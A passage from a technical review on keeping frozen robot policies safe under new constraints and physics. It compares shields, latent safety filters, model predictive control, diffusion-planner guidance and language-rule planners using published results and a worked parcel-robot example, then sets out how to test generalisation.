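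The researchers tested two simulated robots, Point and Car, on four tasks each. In every episode they multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors, which ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training and from 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in the tests. In the tests, three of the tasks also gained two extra hazards. The fourth, driving in a circle between walls, kept its layout, and its damping factor came only from the upper range because the simulator became unstable at low values. The researchers trained each method three times and tested each resulting policy for 100 episodes.

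Rival methods received the true physical factors, whereas the shield had to infer them. The full method still combined high reward with few violations in all the tasks, according to plots without exact figures. It made episodes take 5 to 45 per cent longer to run. Between 7 and 29 per cent of steps triggered the full check, although the shield did not necessarily change the action each time.

The full method has a second ingredient, which does its work before deployment. During training, an extra term discourages the policy from choosing actions with high long-term costs. An operator who already has a finished policy can add the shield but not this training. The researchers' results with PPO-Lag, a standard algorithm for constrained problems, make it possible to separate the two. The table averages the final stage of training over all eight combinations of robot and task:

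| Method | Steps with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| PPO-Lag alone | 3.93% |
| With safety-oriented training | 2.26% |
| With both, 5 sampled actions | 2.60% |
| With both, 10 sampled actions | 2.29% |
| With both, 20 sampled actions | 2.06% |
| With both, 50 sampled actions | 2.33% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the training, and most of that came from a single task, in which Point drives in a circle and violations fell from 13.38 to 2.15 per cent. Neither adding the shield nor sampling more actions made a consistent difference. The researchers attribute this to errors in the predicted states. Choosing the highest-scoring action may make the problem worse because, as with GPI, it favours actions whose scores are overestimated.

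These averages come from physics within the training range, where a policy needs a shield less. In tests outside that range, the shield and the training each did well alone, but less consistently than together. With three runs per method and no published figures, it is hard to say how much an operator would gain by adding only the shield.

### A guarantee that needs a safe action

The researchers prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

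δ + ε(1 − δ),

where ε is the share of steps on which no action passes the check. At δ = 2 per cent, the bound is 2 per cent if a passing action always exists. If none exists on a tenth of the steps, the bound is 11.8 per cent, and if none exists on half of them it is 51 per cent. So the guarantee is strong only where a safe way out is nearly always available.

The proof also assumes that the shield finds a passing action whenever there is one, which holds in the limit of many samples. Suppose each sampled action is safe with probability 0.05. The chance that all N samples are unsafe is 0.95ᴺ, and treating those steps as steps without a safe action gives a more realistic bound:

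| Sampled actions | Chance that none is safe | Bound on unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% |
| 10 | 60% | 61% |
| 50 | 8% | 10% |
| 64 | 4% | 6% |

A probability of 0.05 may be too high, because all the candidates come from the policy, and a policy that has learned to drive down the corridor may almost never propose reversing. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) draws candidates from a second policy trained only for safety and from small random changes to the task policy's proposed action. The filter then takes the passing candidate closest to that proposed action. This worked better overall than carrying out the first action sampled from the safety policy.

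The theorem also assumes that the prediction error stays within Γ with 98 per cent probability at each step, but adaptive conformal inference controls only how often this happens on average over many steps.

### Looking past the next step

The shield usually predicts one or two steps ahead, because errors and computing time grow with each further step. That can be too few steps to prevent a collision. When the parcel robot is one metre from a pole and moving at 1.5 metres per second, its next step looks safe on any floor. On the dry floor it can still stop 77 centimetres short of the pole, but on the polished floor it needs 15 centimetres more than it has, even at full braking.

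Hamilton–Jacobi reachability captures this difference in a single number. Let h(s) be the safety margin in state s, negative if the state is a failure. The reachability value V(s) is the smallest margin that the robot will meet from s onwards if it does everything it can to stay safe:

V(s) = min{ h(s), the highest V available in the next state }.

If the robot can only brake, h is 1 metre on both floors, while V is 0.77 on the dry floor and −0.15 on the polished one. A negative V means failure is already unavoidable. The filter allows an action if V in the predicted next state is above a small threshold, and otherwise switches to the policy that keeps V as high as possible.

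An action value adds up rewards over time, whereas V keeps only the worst moment. Reinforcement learning can approximate it with a discounted version of the formula:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min{ h(s), the highest V available in the next state }.

The formula needs h and a prediction of the next state. A robot with cameras can get both from a world model, which compresses each image into a short vector z, called the latent state, and predicts how each action changes z. A latent safety filter computes V on these vectors. Engineers can then include failures that are hard to write as a formula but easy to label in images, such as spilling a bag.

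### Showing the filter what to avoid

Most latent filters recognise failures with a classifier trained in advance, so a new kind of failure requires retraining. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the operator describe the hazard with a picture of the outcome to avoid. The steps are:

1. Before deployment, the engineers train a small network, the projector, to make two scenes similar when the objects in them are in similar places. The margin h is the negative of this similarity.
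2. They train V(z; z_c) inside the world model. Each imagined run uses a randomly chosen training image z_c as the outcome to avoid, so V learns to handle many hazards.
3. They label pairs of images as showing the same failure or different ones. Conformal prediction then sets the similarity threshold so that it catches a chosen share of the matching pairs.
4. At deployment, the operator supplies a picture. The filter encodes it as z_c and overrides any action that would bring V down to the threshold.

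An operator can change the size of the forbidden zone without retraining, because subtracting a constant from every margin subtracts the same constant from V. In a simulated driving task, Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the same filter for zones with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres. The car's closest approach to the zone's centre averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, respectively.

They also started the car from 250 positions from which a perfect driver would have stayed out of the zone:

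| Filter | Share of runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|
| AnySafe, any zone | 0.924 |
| Latent filter trained for one zone | 0.908 |
| AnySafe without the projector | 0.836 |
| Filter with the car's exact position, any zone | 0.988 |

AnySafe did about as well as the single-purpose filter, and the difference of four runs could easily be chance. But its value function classed 8.2 per cent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4.1 per cent for the single-purpose filter.

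Agrawal and colleagues calibrate the similarity measure but not V, and they assume that errors in V are small. Their simulation suggests that these errors are not small, because the car entered the zone in 7.6 per cent of the runs it could have completed safely, even though they had set the threshold to catch 99.5 per cent of matching pairs.

Agrawal and colleagues tested their filter, AnySafe, with a real Franka robot arm. A person steered the arm to sweep sweets across a table with a brush, and AnySafe had to keep the sweets out of the place shown in a picture. The team recorded 30 sweeps towards forbidden places and replayed them with the filter on. The sweets came too close to those places in under 2 per cent of the recorded states. Three filters, each trained for one region, did worse, as expected when the forbidden place lay between their regions. Given a picture of such a place, only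 AnySafe detected the danger.

The picture has to resemble the images used to train the world model. For the closed corridor, the manager could use an old photograph of the robot at the corridor's north end. A photograph of a cable would not help, because the training images contained no cables and a projector trained on positions might ignore the cable.

Tabbara and colleagues replace the picture with a sentence, such as an instruction to avoid certain objects. They built a filter because vision-language-action models often fail to follow safety instructions that did not appear in training, so adding the sentence to the task prompt may have little effect. In simulated tasks of moving objects, wiping a table and stacking blocks, their filter reduced violations. It also transferred partly to constraints left out of training, but these belonged to the same families as the training constraints.

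### When the imagined future is wrong

Every latent filter relies on its world model. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show a failure in which a simulated car heads into an obstacle that it never enters in the training data. The model has no data from that region and predicts that the car will jump to a safe spot, so V rates the action as safe.

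Their filter, UNISafe, treats an unreliable prediction as a failure in itself. If u is the disagreement among an ensemble of models and u_max the largest disagreement allowed, the margin becomes

h = min{ margin to known failures, κ(u_max − u) }, where κ is a positive scaling factor.

Because V accounts for future states, the filter turns the robot away before it reaches a state from which every route leads to unfamiliar ones. An ordinary novelty detector would only raise an alarm. The measure of disagreement between the models excludes noise that each model already predicts, because otherwise the filter would steer the robot away from anything unpredictable.

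Seo and colleagues also avoid treating single steps as exchangeable. They take a high quantile of the disagreement within each recorded run, then set u_max from these quantiles across runs, which assumes only that whole runs are exchangeable. This threshold limits how often the filter flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but it does not guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of new hazards.

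In one test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top one falling off. Each filter had 1,000 random starts:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, expected noise not removed | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

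UNISafe halved failures compared with no filter, but it replaced more than a third of the actions. The researchers also tested it on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower. When they replayed 50 runs that had brought the tower down, it fell in fewer of them with UNISafe than with an ordinary latent filter.

The ensemble's members can all make the same wrong prediction, a weakness described earlier. Cao and Bansal demonstrate this with a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone. None of the 1,500 training runs contained such a zone, yet disagreement stayed low everywhere, and UNISafe did not prevent the car from colliding.

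ACoFi, the method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjusts the switching threshold according to how much V changes after each new observation. Its guarantee limits the rate of actions that are unsafe according to the learned V, and Cao and Bansal point out that a V trained on the wrong physics can be perfectly self-consistent.

After each step, their own filter measures its prediction error, the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the camera shows. Adaptive conformal inference turns these errors into a radius, and the filter acts on the lowest V within that radius of the next prediction. In the slippery zone, the errors rose, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time. When few errors are available, the filter starts with the largest radius allowed, so it is cautious at first, whereas Adaptive Shielding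 starts without a margin.

The limit on the radius is also a weak point. Cao and Bansal set it from calibration runs, and their guarantee assumes that the new run resembles those. If a polished floor causes errors larger than the limit on every step, the radius cannot grow enough to cover them.

No margin helps if the latent state leaves out the hazard. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state, so the filter treats them alike. For example, a corridor with a thin grey cable could have the same latent state as one without it.

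### Slippery floors and unknown rooms

The best evidence from real robots comes from *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024). Its filter for four-legged robots adapts to new obstacles and new physics at the same time. The filter uses a network that estimates V from the robot's position, a laser scan of its surroundings and a bound on how far the floor may push it off course. To train the network, Lin, Peng and Bansal computed nearly exact values of V in 1,000 random simulated layouts with up to ten round obstacles. They did not train it on the walking policies it later protected.

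The robot estimates the bound while it walks. Suppose its commands should have taken it 2.0 metres in two seconds and it went 2.6. The disturbance is then 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 metres per second. The software collects such estimates over two seconds, discards the extremes and sets the bound to the mean plus two standard deviations. A larger bound lowers V near obstacles, so the filter intervenes sooner. When it intervenes, it searches for the speed and turn closest to the planned ones that keep the robot safe against the worst disturbance within the bound.

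On a real Unitree Go1, Lin and colleagues tested five combinations of planner and walking policy in a maze, ten times each. They repeated the tests with an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle. The first two rows add up all five combinations. ABS is an earlier method whose filter was trained for one particular walking policy:

| Filter | Collisions, normal floor | Collisions, oily floor |
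|---|---|---|
| None | 31 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Lin and colleagues | 1 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| ABS, on its own policy | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The filter prevented most collisions on both floors without changing any weights. In simulation, with a planner that ignored obstacles, the full filter reduced the collision rate from 80 to 8 per cent. Without the estimate of the disturbance, the rate fell only to 79 per cent.

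Nine collisions on the oily floor are still too many for a robot among people. Lin and colleagues say that the estimate inevitably lags behind a change, so the robot can crash before the filter adapts. The conformal calibration of V uses simulated layouts, and they cannot carry it over to real buildings. It adds a margin of 49 centimetres for an error rate of 1 per cent. In narrow corridors like the one where the parcel robot works, this margin made their robot too cautious, so they switched the calibration off and ignored laser readings from outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot.

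Later filters are designed to react faster. *LBA-CBF* keeps a set of possible dynamics models, ranks them by their errors over a short recent window, and chooses a control input that is safe under every model that still fits. Measurements from before a change in floor stop counting once they fall outside that window, whereas some older adaptive filters narrow their range of possible dynamics as data accumulate and never widen it. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) handles both a new hazard and new dynamics with one learned value function, whose inputs include a racetrack's shape and the tyres' grip.

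### When nothing passes the check

All these filters need a rule for when no action is acceptable. Adaptive Shielding takes the highest-scoring candidate. Lin and colleagues add a slack variable, which lets the filter break its safety condition slightly at a heavy penalty, so the calculation always produces a command. Both rules keep the robot moving without making the chosen action safe.

Keeping extra distance around a robot can prevent a collision when its safety filter briefly lapses. In hardware tests in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the computed safety value briefly dropped below zero, and this margin prevented a collision while the filter recovered.

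*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) gives examples in which stopping as a last resort causes harm. Sudden braking can spill a hot drink, and a robot that freezes in mid-movement may lose its balance. For the parcel robot under the falling panels, driving on and reversing are forbidden too, because both would take it under more panels. A filter that only sorts actions into safe and unsafe cannot choose among these options, and one that scores them by their safety margin at the next step may keep the robot where it is. The robot needs to plan the whole route so that it can compare how long each way out would leave it exposed.

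## Planning ahead under a newly added constraint

An agent with a world model can use its predictions to compare whole routes. Suppose panels start to fall when the parcel robot is halfway down the corridor, 10 steps from the desk and 10 from the lift. Six of the steps ahead lie under loose panels, as do two of the steps back to the lift. The robot can score a plan of H actions by its predicted reward r̂ minus a charge for its predicted cost ĉ:

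Σ γᵗ r̂ₜ − λ Σ ĉₜ, summed over the H steps,

where ĉ is 1 for a step under a panel and λ is the number of points charged for it. With H = 40, the robot has three main options:

| Plan | Steps to the desk | Steps under panels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 10 | 6 | 90.4 − 6λ |
| Reverse, then take the back route | 40 | 2 | 66.9 − 2λ |
| Stay under a panel | Never arrives | 40 | −40λ |

The robot drives on if λ is below 5.9 and reverses if λ is higher. The operator can instead set a hard limit, Σ ĉₜ ≤ B. A limit of two steps allows only reversing. A limit of zero rules out every plan, so the software needs a second rule, such as taking the plan with the lowest cost.

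Model predictive control searches for a plan in a loop:

1. The software samples many sequences of actions.
2. The model simulates where each one leads.
3. The software discards sequences that break the limit, or subtracts the penalty from their scores.
4. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence.
5. It observes where it ended up and starts again.

A new constraint changes only step 3, so every learned weight can stay fixed. SAS also simulates runs before acting, but it ranks them by familiarity and has no way to add a new constraint.

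### What the frozen policy and values contribute

Randomly sampling action sequences rarely finds a useful plan. With four possible moves per step, the chance of sampling ten steps straight down the corridor is about one in a million. The frozen policy can propose sequences instead. As with the action filters, though, it may never propose reversing, so the software also needs another source of candidates.

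A frozen value function V, which estimates the reward still to come from a state, lets the robot plan over fewer steps. The software adds γᴴ V(s_H) to each plan's score, where s_H is the state at the end of an H-step plan. After 20 steps of reversing and starting round the back, the robot has earned no reward but is 20 steps from the desk. V is 81.8 in that state, so the plan gets the correct score of 66.9.

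With only 10 steps, the same method goes wrong. Reversing now ends at the lift, where V is also 81.8 because the best route from the lift in training was through the corridor. The plan scores 74.0 − 2λ, which includes no penalty for going back under the panels. Engineers can correct this with successor features, which let them recalculate V with a weight for the new hazard.

### How prediction errors build up

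Step 2 feeds each prediction into the next, so errors accumulate. Suppose the model adds an error of 0.01 metres at every step and the existing error grows by 10 per cent a step:

eₜ₊₁ = 1.1 eₜ + 0.01, starting from e₀ = 0.

After n steps the error is 0.01 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1, or 0.06 metres after 5 steps, 0.16 after 10 and 0.57 after 20. If the plan keeps the robot 0.2 metres from every obstacle, the error exceeds that margin at step 12. Halving the error added at each step delays this only to step 17. Zhu, Wang and colleagues argue in *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization* (2024) that this compounding restricts many model-based methods to short, simple tasks.

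Replanning helps because the robot starts each new plan from its observed position. But at the first step it still has to choose between driving on and reversing, and that choice depends on the distant predictions.

The model's predictions can be worst near the hazard. The robot has driven the corridor thousands of times, so its model predicts ordinary driving there well. But the robot has never driven over a fallen panel, and nothing in its training data would lead the model to predict a stuck wheel. The search also tends to select action sequences whose cost the model underestimates, just as GPI tends to select actions whose values are overestimated.

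Each remedy has a drawback. Planning only 5 steps ahead keeps the error to 6 centimetres, but the robot may then drive into a dead end that it could have avoided. An ensemble of five models takes five times as much computation as a single model, and the slippery-zone test by Cao and Bansal showed that all its members can be wrong at the same time. A margin of 57 centimetres on each side would cover the error at step 20, but a robot 50 centimetres wide would then need a passage 1.64 metres wide.

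### Generating a whole trajectory at once

Diffusion planners generate all the steps of a trajectory together instead of feeding one predicted step into the next. Engineers add random noise to recorded trajectories and train a network to predict the noise. To make a plan, the software starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until a trajectory is left. Janner and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 with a planner called Diffuser.

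The network reproduces the kinds of routes in its training data, including those through a corridor that has since closed. Engineers can change the routes it generates without retraining by intervening during denoising. *D-SafeMPC* (2026) relies entirely on this intervention. It trains its model on trajectories from places without obstacles, then adds the obstacles as soft constraints during planning.

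The simplest intervention is gradient guidance, which shifts the unfinished trajectory in the direction that most reduces a new cost. *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (2025) tests a version with three shifts and a step size of 0.05. If the cost is half the square of the trajectory's depth inside the forbidden zone, each shift reduces that depth by 5 per cent, so three shifts reduce a depth of 10 centimetres to 8.6. The shifts get smaller as the trajectory nears the edge of the zone, and the network may move it back towards the routes it learned.

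Projection replaces the trajectory with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. For example, if a point is 30 centimetres from the centre of a forbidden circle with a radius of 50 centimetres, projection moves it 20 centimetres outwards. SafeDiffuser (2023) instead requires each round of noise removal to satisfy a safety condition borrowed from control theory. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) points out that the resulting safety guarantee covers the unfinished trajectories produced during noise removal, but not the trajectory the robot finally drives.

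Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026), in *DiRecT*, object to constraining the drafts at all. A half-finished trajectory is full of noise and nobody will drive it, so forcing it into the safe region distorts the plan for no benefit. At each round, their method estimates the finished trajectory x̂ from the current draft x, finds a nearby trajectory x̂_safe that satisfies the constraints, and moves the draft by a scaled version of the difference:

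x ← x + α (x̂_safe − x̂), where α is close to 0 at the start and approaches 1 as the noise disappears.

Only the last round has to produce a safe trajectory. If the solver finds one there, the plan satisfies the constraints.

### Tests with new obstacles

Giaretta and colleagues added obstacles that were absent from training to two simulated tasks. In the first, a ball has to cross a maze. In the second, a robot arm has to reach a line without touching six pillars or entering the new forbidden regions. Each method had 100 runs per task:

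| Method | Maze: safe runs | Maze: task score | Maze: planning time | Arm: safe runs | Arm: reached goal | Arm: planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, unsteered | 0% | 1.60 | 0.3 s | 6% | 96% | 0.2 s |
| Gradient guidance | 0% | 1.62 | 3.6 s | 88% | 98% | 6.6 s |
| Projection at every round | 78% | 0.16 | 113 s | 77% | 97% | 1.4 s |
| SafeDiffuser | 0% | 0.74 | 510 s | 37% | 82% | 18.9 s |
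| DiRecT | 94% | 1.62 | 98 s | 100% | 100% | 0.7 s |

The maze results are for the harder of two obstacle layouts. On the easier one, DiRecT was safe in 97 per cent of runs and the next best method in 22 per cent. Projection looks fairly safe on the harder layout, but it scored only 0.16, so the ball probably seldom got far. SafeDiffuser averaged 279 steps inside obstacles, more than the unsteered planner's 104.

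DiRecT's lead is too large to be due to chance, but its developers adapted the rival methods themselves. 100 safe runs out of 100 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. The 98 seconds needed to plan in the maze would be acceptable before the parcel robot sets out, but not once panels are falling.

A plan can also pass every check and still hit something, because most planners check only separate points along the route. Suppose two neighbouring points on the parcel robot's route are 30 centimetres apart and lie on the edge of a circle with a 50-centimetre radius. The straight line between them cuts 2.3 centimetres into the circle. If the points are 60 centimetres apart, it cuts in by 10 centimetres. The checks can miss a thin cable entirely if it lies between two points.

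*Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence* (Amiri, Didari and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by describing the route as a polynomial curve. The squared distance to an obstacle is then also a polynomial in time, and the paper's planner, GlobMP, checks that this distance stays large enough throughout the movement. GlobMP can also correct a route proposed by a learned planner while staying within a set distance of that route.

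Tests on teams of simulated robots also compared GlobMP with DiRecT. On one map with 12 robots, GlobMP found a valid plan for every starting arrangement, while DiRecT found none. On another, with 21 robots and the strictest speed limit, DiRecT succeeded every time, while GlobMP succeeded in 45 per cent of cases. An operator therefore cannot assume a planner will do as well in a new building as in the published tests.

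### Replanning at every step

Lakshminarayanan, Phadake and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control*, combine a frozen diffusion planner with the loop of model predictive control. Their method, TCA-DPC, measures how badly a plan Y breaks the new constraints with a penalty Φ(Y), which is zero for a safe plan. It then aims to draw plans with probability proportional to

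P(Y) × e^(−βΦ(Y)), where P(Y) is the frozen planner's own probability.

Suppose the planner chooses an unsafe route 90 per cent of the time, with Φ = 0.01, and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. Setting β = 10 raises the safe route's share only to 11 per cent, while β = 500 raises it to 94 per cent. Safe routes keep their probabilities relative to one another. A route with zero probability under P stays at zero, so if every recorded delivery used the corridor, no value of β will make the robot go round the back.

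At each step, the software works as follows:

1. It takes four sets of random noise and adjusts them five times, using gradients of the penalty through the whole planner. The gradients change the noise and leave the network's weights alone.
2. It turns each set into a plan of eight steps and checks the plans.
3. It updates β by 500 × (f − 0.25), where f is the share of plans that failed. Four failures raise β by 375, and four passes lower it by 125.
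4. Among the plans that passed, it picks the one closest to the previous plan, and the robot carries out the first action.

If no plan passes, the software tries up to ten more adjustments. It then continues the previous plan for at most three steps, after which it chooses the plan whose worst violation is smallest. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe these fallbacks as heuristics without a guarantee.

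They tested TCA-DPC on the same arm task, with a planner trained on 96 human demonstrations covering 24 routes. The table averages three layouts of new forbidden regions, with 50 runs each. A success is a run that reaches the goal without entering a forbidden region:

| Method | Success, no margin | Steps in violation per run | Success, 2.5 cm margin | Steps in violation per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
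| Frozen planner alone | 6% | 16.7 | 6% | 16.7 |
| Checking plans without adjusting the noise | 61% | 3.2 | 34% | 6.8 |
| TCA-DPC | 83% | 0.7 | 96% | 0.1 |

Without a margin, the arm can enter a forbidden region even when its plan passes the check, because its real movements differ slightly from the predicted ones. The margin prevents most of these entries for TCA-DPC but hurts the method that only checks plans, because fewer plans pass and it uses fallbacks in 31 per cent of steps, compared with 12 per cent without the margin.

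DPCC, an earlier method that uses projection, succeeded in 71 per cent of runs without a margin. With the margin it had no violations, so it is the better choice when engineers can describe the forbidden region exactly and leave a margin around it. TCA-DPC needs only a penalty and its gradient. It takes about a second per step on a data-centre graphics processor, while DPCC takes 0.7 seconds. At its usual speed, the parcel robot would travel 1.5 metres in one second.

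A planner can also account for its backup while generating a plan. *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025) steers the diffusion process towards plans from which a backup planner can still reach safety. When the researchers restricted the backup planner, the share of safe and successful runs under an earlier method, RAIL, fell from 90 to 60 per cent. The new method roughly halved the number of times the backup planner had to intervene.

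### Choosing among outcomes in the data

Zhu and colleagues avoid simulating steps altogether. Their model learns which long-term outcomes ψ can follow from each state, where an outcome is the discounted sum of features along one trajectory. A second network, the readout policy, gives the action that leads towards a chosen outcome. Given the weights w for a new reward, the software selects

the outcome ψ with the highest ψ · w, provided that p(ψ | s) ≥ ε.

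The threshold ε excludes outcomes that the data barely support. With a penalty of one point per corridor step, the parcel robot at the lift picks the back-route outcome, as it would with GPI, and uses the readout policy to choose its first move.

Unlike GPI, this method can join pieces of different trajectories. It learns each outcome as the features of the current step plus γ times an outcome available from the next state. If some trajectories go from the lift to the printer room and others go from there to the desk, the model can learn the combined route even though no trajectory in the data contains it. On three simulated tasks whose data showed only separate halves of each task, the method succeeded in 40 to 66 per cent of attempts, while two methods that cannot join trajectories never succeeded.

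None of the following tests added a hazard. In the one closest to a closed corridor, a four-legged robot could take either of two paths to one corner of a maze and was rewarded for using a particular one. The method scored 139 and 142 on the two versions of this test, while an agent trained only to reach goals scored 72 and 83 because it could not account for the preference. In medium-sized mazes with new goals, the method's returns were 624 and 631, and none of six competing methods exceeded 418. It was weaker at making a one-legged robot hop forwards, where it scored 566 and a competing model-based method scored 982.

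Random outcomes are a more serious safety problem. Zhu and colleagues derive the method for worlds where an action always has the same result. If the corridor has a 5 per cent chance of a 100-point crash, the data contain many crash-free trips worth 81.8 points. The software selects that outcome over the back route's 74.0, as if the robot could choose not to crash. The threshold ε does not help, since 95 per cent of corridor trips are crash-free. The method did cope with some random noise in the robot's movements, but such noise is much milder than a rare disaster.

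### Steering robot foundation policies

Robot foundation policies are large models trained on many tasks, and their owners often cannot retrain them for one building. Many of these policies generate movements by diffusion, so the same kinds of guidance apply. *VLS* (2026) uses a vision-language model to write a reward function for the scene it observes, and the gradient of that function steers the frozen policy as it removes the noise. The researchers used it on a real Franka arm when objects, surroundings or instructions differed from those in training. An operator does not have to write a formula for the hazard, but the reward will omit any hazard that the vision-language model fails to detect, such as a cable.

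Other methods change the policy's inputs or its internal features. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) trains a separate language policy to reword the instructions during the task, and to refuse when it should. *SteerAct* (2026) uses a few successful and failed runs to find one internal feature linked to success, then adjusts that feature while the robot works. This makes a known task more reliable, but *SteerAct* has no direct way to specify a new constraint such as a closed corridor.

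### Rules in plain language

Some hazards depend on what the objects are and cannot be drawn as a region on a map. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep a growing list of written safety rules, called the Constraint Space. For each task, a small network selects the rules that apply, and GPT-5.5 plans a sequence of actions such as grasping and placing. A second model, the Safety Inspector, checks the plan. If the plan fails, the inspector supplies a corrected set of rules and the planner tries again. After three failures, the robot calls a person. In one demonstration with a real robot, the original plan was to put a roll of tape on a shelf, and the revised plan first moved nearby scissors out of the way.

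The inspector can add new rules to the list, and these remain available for later tasks. Adding a rule changes no weights, but the system also uses approved corrections to update the small selection network and a set of LoRA weights in the inspector. The system as a whole therefore does not qualify as zero-update adaptation.

Selecting the rules is the weakest part. In 150 new situations, the trained selection network found 37 per cent of the rules that applied, compared with 24 per cent for a search by similarity of meaning. The best inspector was much more reliable, passing or failing plans correctly in 97.7 per cent of cases. But when it correctly rejected a plan, its full correction matched the expected one only 67 per cent of the time.

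Wu and colleagues also ran the system through 50 scenes in five groups of ten, updating it after each group. A person judged the plan safe and complete in 30, 40, 20, 20 and 50 per cent of the scenes in each successive group. The last group had only two more successful plans than the first, a difference that could easily be chance. An operator who must keep all weights frozen could still let the list of rules grow, but the experiment does not separate the effect of new rules from that of the weight updates.

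## Testing whether the adaptation holds up in new environments

Any of these methods can work in one building and fail in the next. Before the parcel robot's engineers rely on one, they can test it in five steps:

1. Name the change. It may be a new cost function, a new budget, new dynamics or a hazard that nobody describes to the robot.
2. Fix the method and all its settings before anyone sees the test cases.
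3. On the same cases, run the frozen policy without the adaptation, and an agent retrained for the new conditions.
4. Make the change more severe until the method fails.
5. Report reward, violations, interventions and delay as separate numbers.

The engineers have to choose the settings before the test, because some settings will look good by luck. Suppose they try ten values of the risk weight c for 100 episodes each, and the true hit rate is 20 per cent for all ten. The lowest measured rate will be about 14 per cent on average, which looks like a gain of 6 points even though c makes no difference. They can avoid this by tuning c on one set of corridor closures and testing it on another.

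The two comparison agents in step 3 show how much of the possible improvement the adaptation achieves. If the unadapted robot goes under loose panels on 40 deliveries in 100, the adapted one on 15 and the retrained one on 5, the adaptation prevents 25 of the 35 entries that retraining would prevent. Without the retrained agent, it would be unclear whether the remaining 15 were due to a weak method or a difficult building.

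Many researchers also report the generalisation gap, which is performance in training conditions minus performance in new ones. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero, because it does equally badly in both. It recommends judging methods mainly by performance in the new conditions.

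### How far to push the change

Testing at a single level of severity can miss the point at which a guarantee fails. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tests a method that lets a vision-language-action model decline to act, with a threshold meant to keep violations at or below 5 per cent. The median violation rate stayed within that bound in four of five test conditions but exceeded it in the fifth, where a parameter σ left the range used for calibration. The median rate rose from 2.7 per cent under normal conditions to 5.4 per cent at σ = 0.21, 8.7 per cent at 0.25 and 11.2 per cent at 0.30.

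At σ = 0.25 the model also acted in 84 per cent of cases, up from 78 per cent under normal conditions, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have seen nothing wrong. The paper's remedy is to calibrate on a wider range than the operator expects to meet, for example up to 0.20 for a deployment that should stay below 0.15.

Friction has a natural scale, but a cluttered table does not. *SEVI* (2026) measures such changes on real hardware with the Mahalanobis distance

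M = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ],

where z is the safety network's internal description of the situation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of z in familiar runs. In a task with a USB cable, M averaged about 1.2 in familiar runs and exceeded 8.5 when the researchers added distracting objects or varied the cable. The distance shows that a test really differs from training, but a small value does not prove the reverse, because the network's features may leave out the hazard.

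### Why one score is not enough

A robot that never leaves the lift has no violations, but it also fails its task. If a filter replaces every action, the robot may stay safe, but the test reveals little about the policy because the filter is choosing the actions. *Adaptive Shielding* sets a good example by reporting return, violations, running time and how often the shield's full check starts separately.

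Delay consists of the computing time per decision and the number of steps between a change and the robot's response. The second matters more on a polished floor. To measure it, the engineers have to introduce the change mid-episode and record when the robot's behaviour changes.

### New cases that lie between old ones

A new test case can still be close to the training conditions. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Interpolation tests the agent within this set of training conditions. Combinatorial interpolation uses values that are each within their trained range but were not combined in training. Extrapolation sets at least one value outside its trained range.

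Gravity does not vary in an office, but the same reasoning applies to any two factors that multiply. In the table below, a gravity of 1 is normal gravity. The last column adds the parcel robot's stopping distance from 1.5 metres per second, which ranged from 11 to 23 centimetres in training.

| Friction | Gravity | Relation to training | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | Interpolation | 16 cm |
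| 0.8 | 0.8 | New combination | 18 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | New combination | 46 cm |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | Extrapolation on both | 19 cm |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation on friction | 115 cm |

When the friction and gravity factors are both 0.5, the robot has met each value in training, but it needs twice the longest stopping distance it met there. With friction at 0.4 and gravity at 1.5, both values are new, but the stopping distance is within the training range. Engineers should therefore check the range of the quantity that causes the harm, in this case stopping distance, as well as the range of each input.

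The survey is inconsistent about the third row. Kirk and colleagues give it as an example of combinatorial interpolation, which they define as lying inside the convex hull of the training conditions (the smallest region without dents that contains them all). But friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5 everywhere in this hull, so the third row falls outside it.

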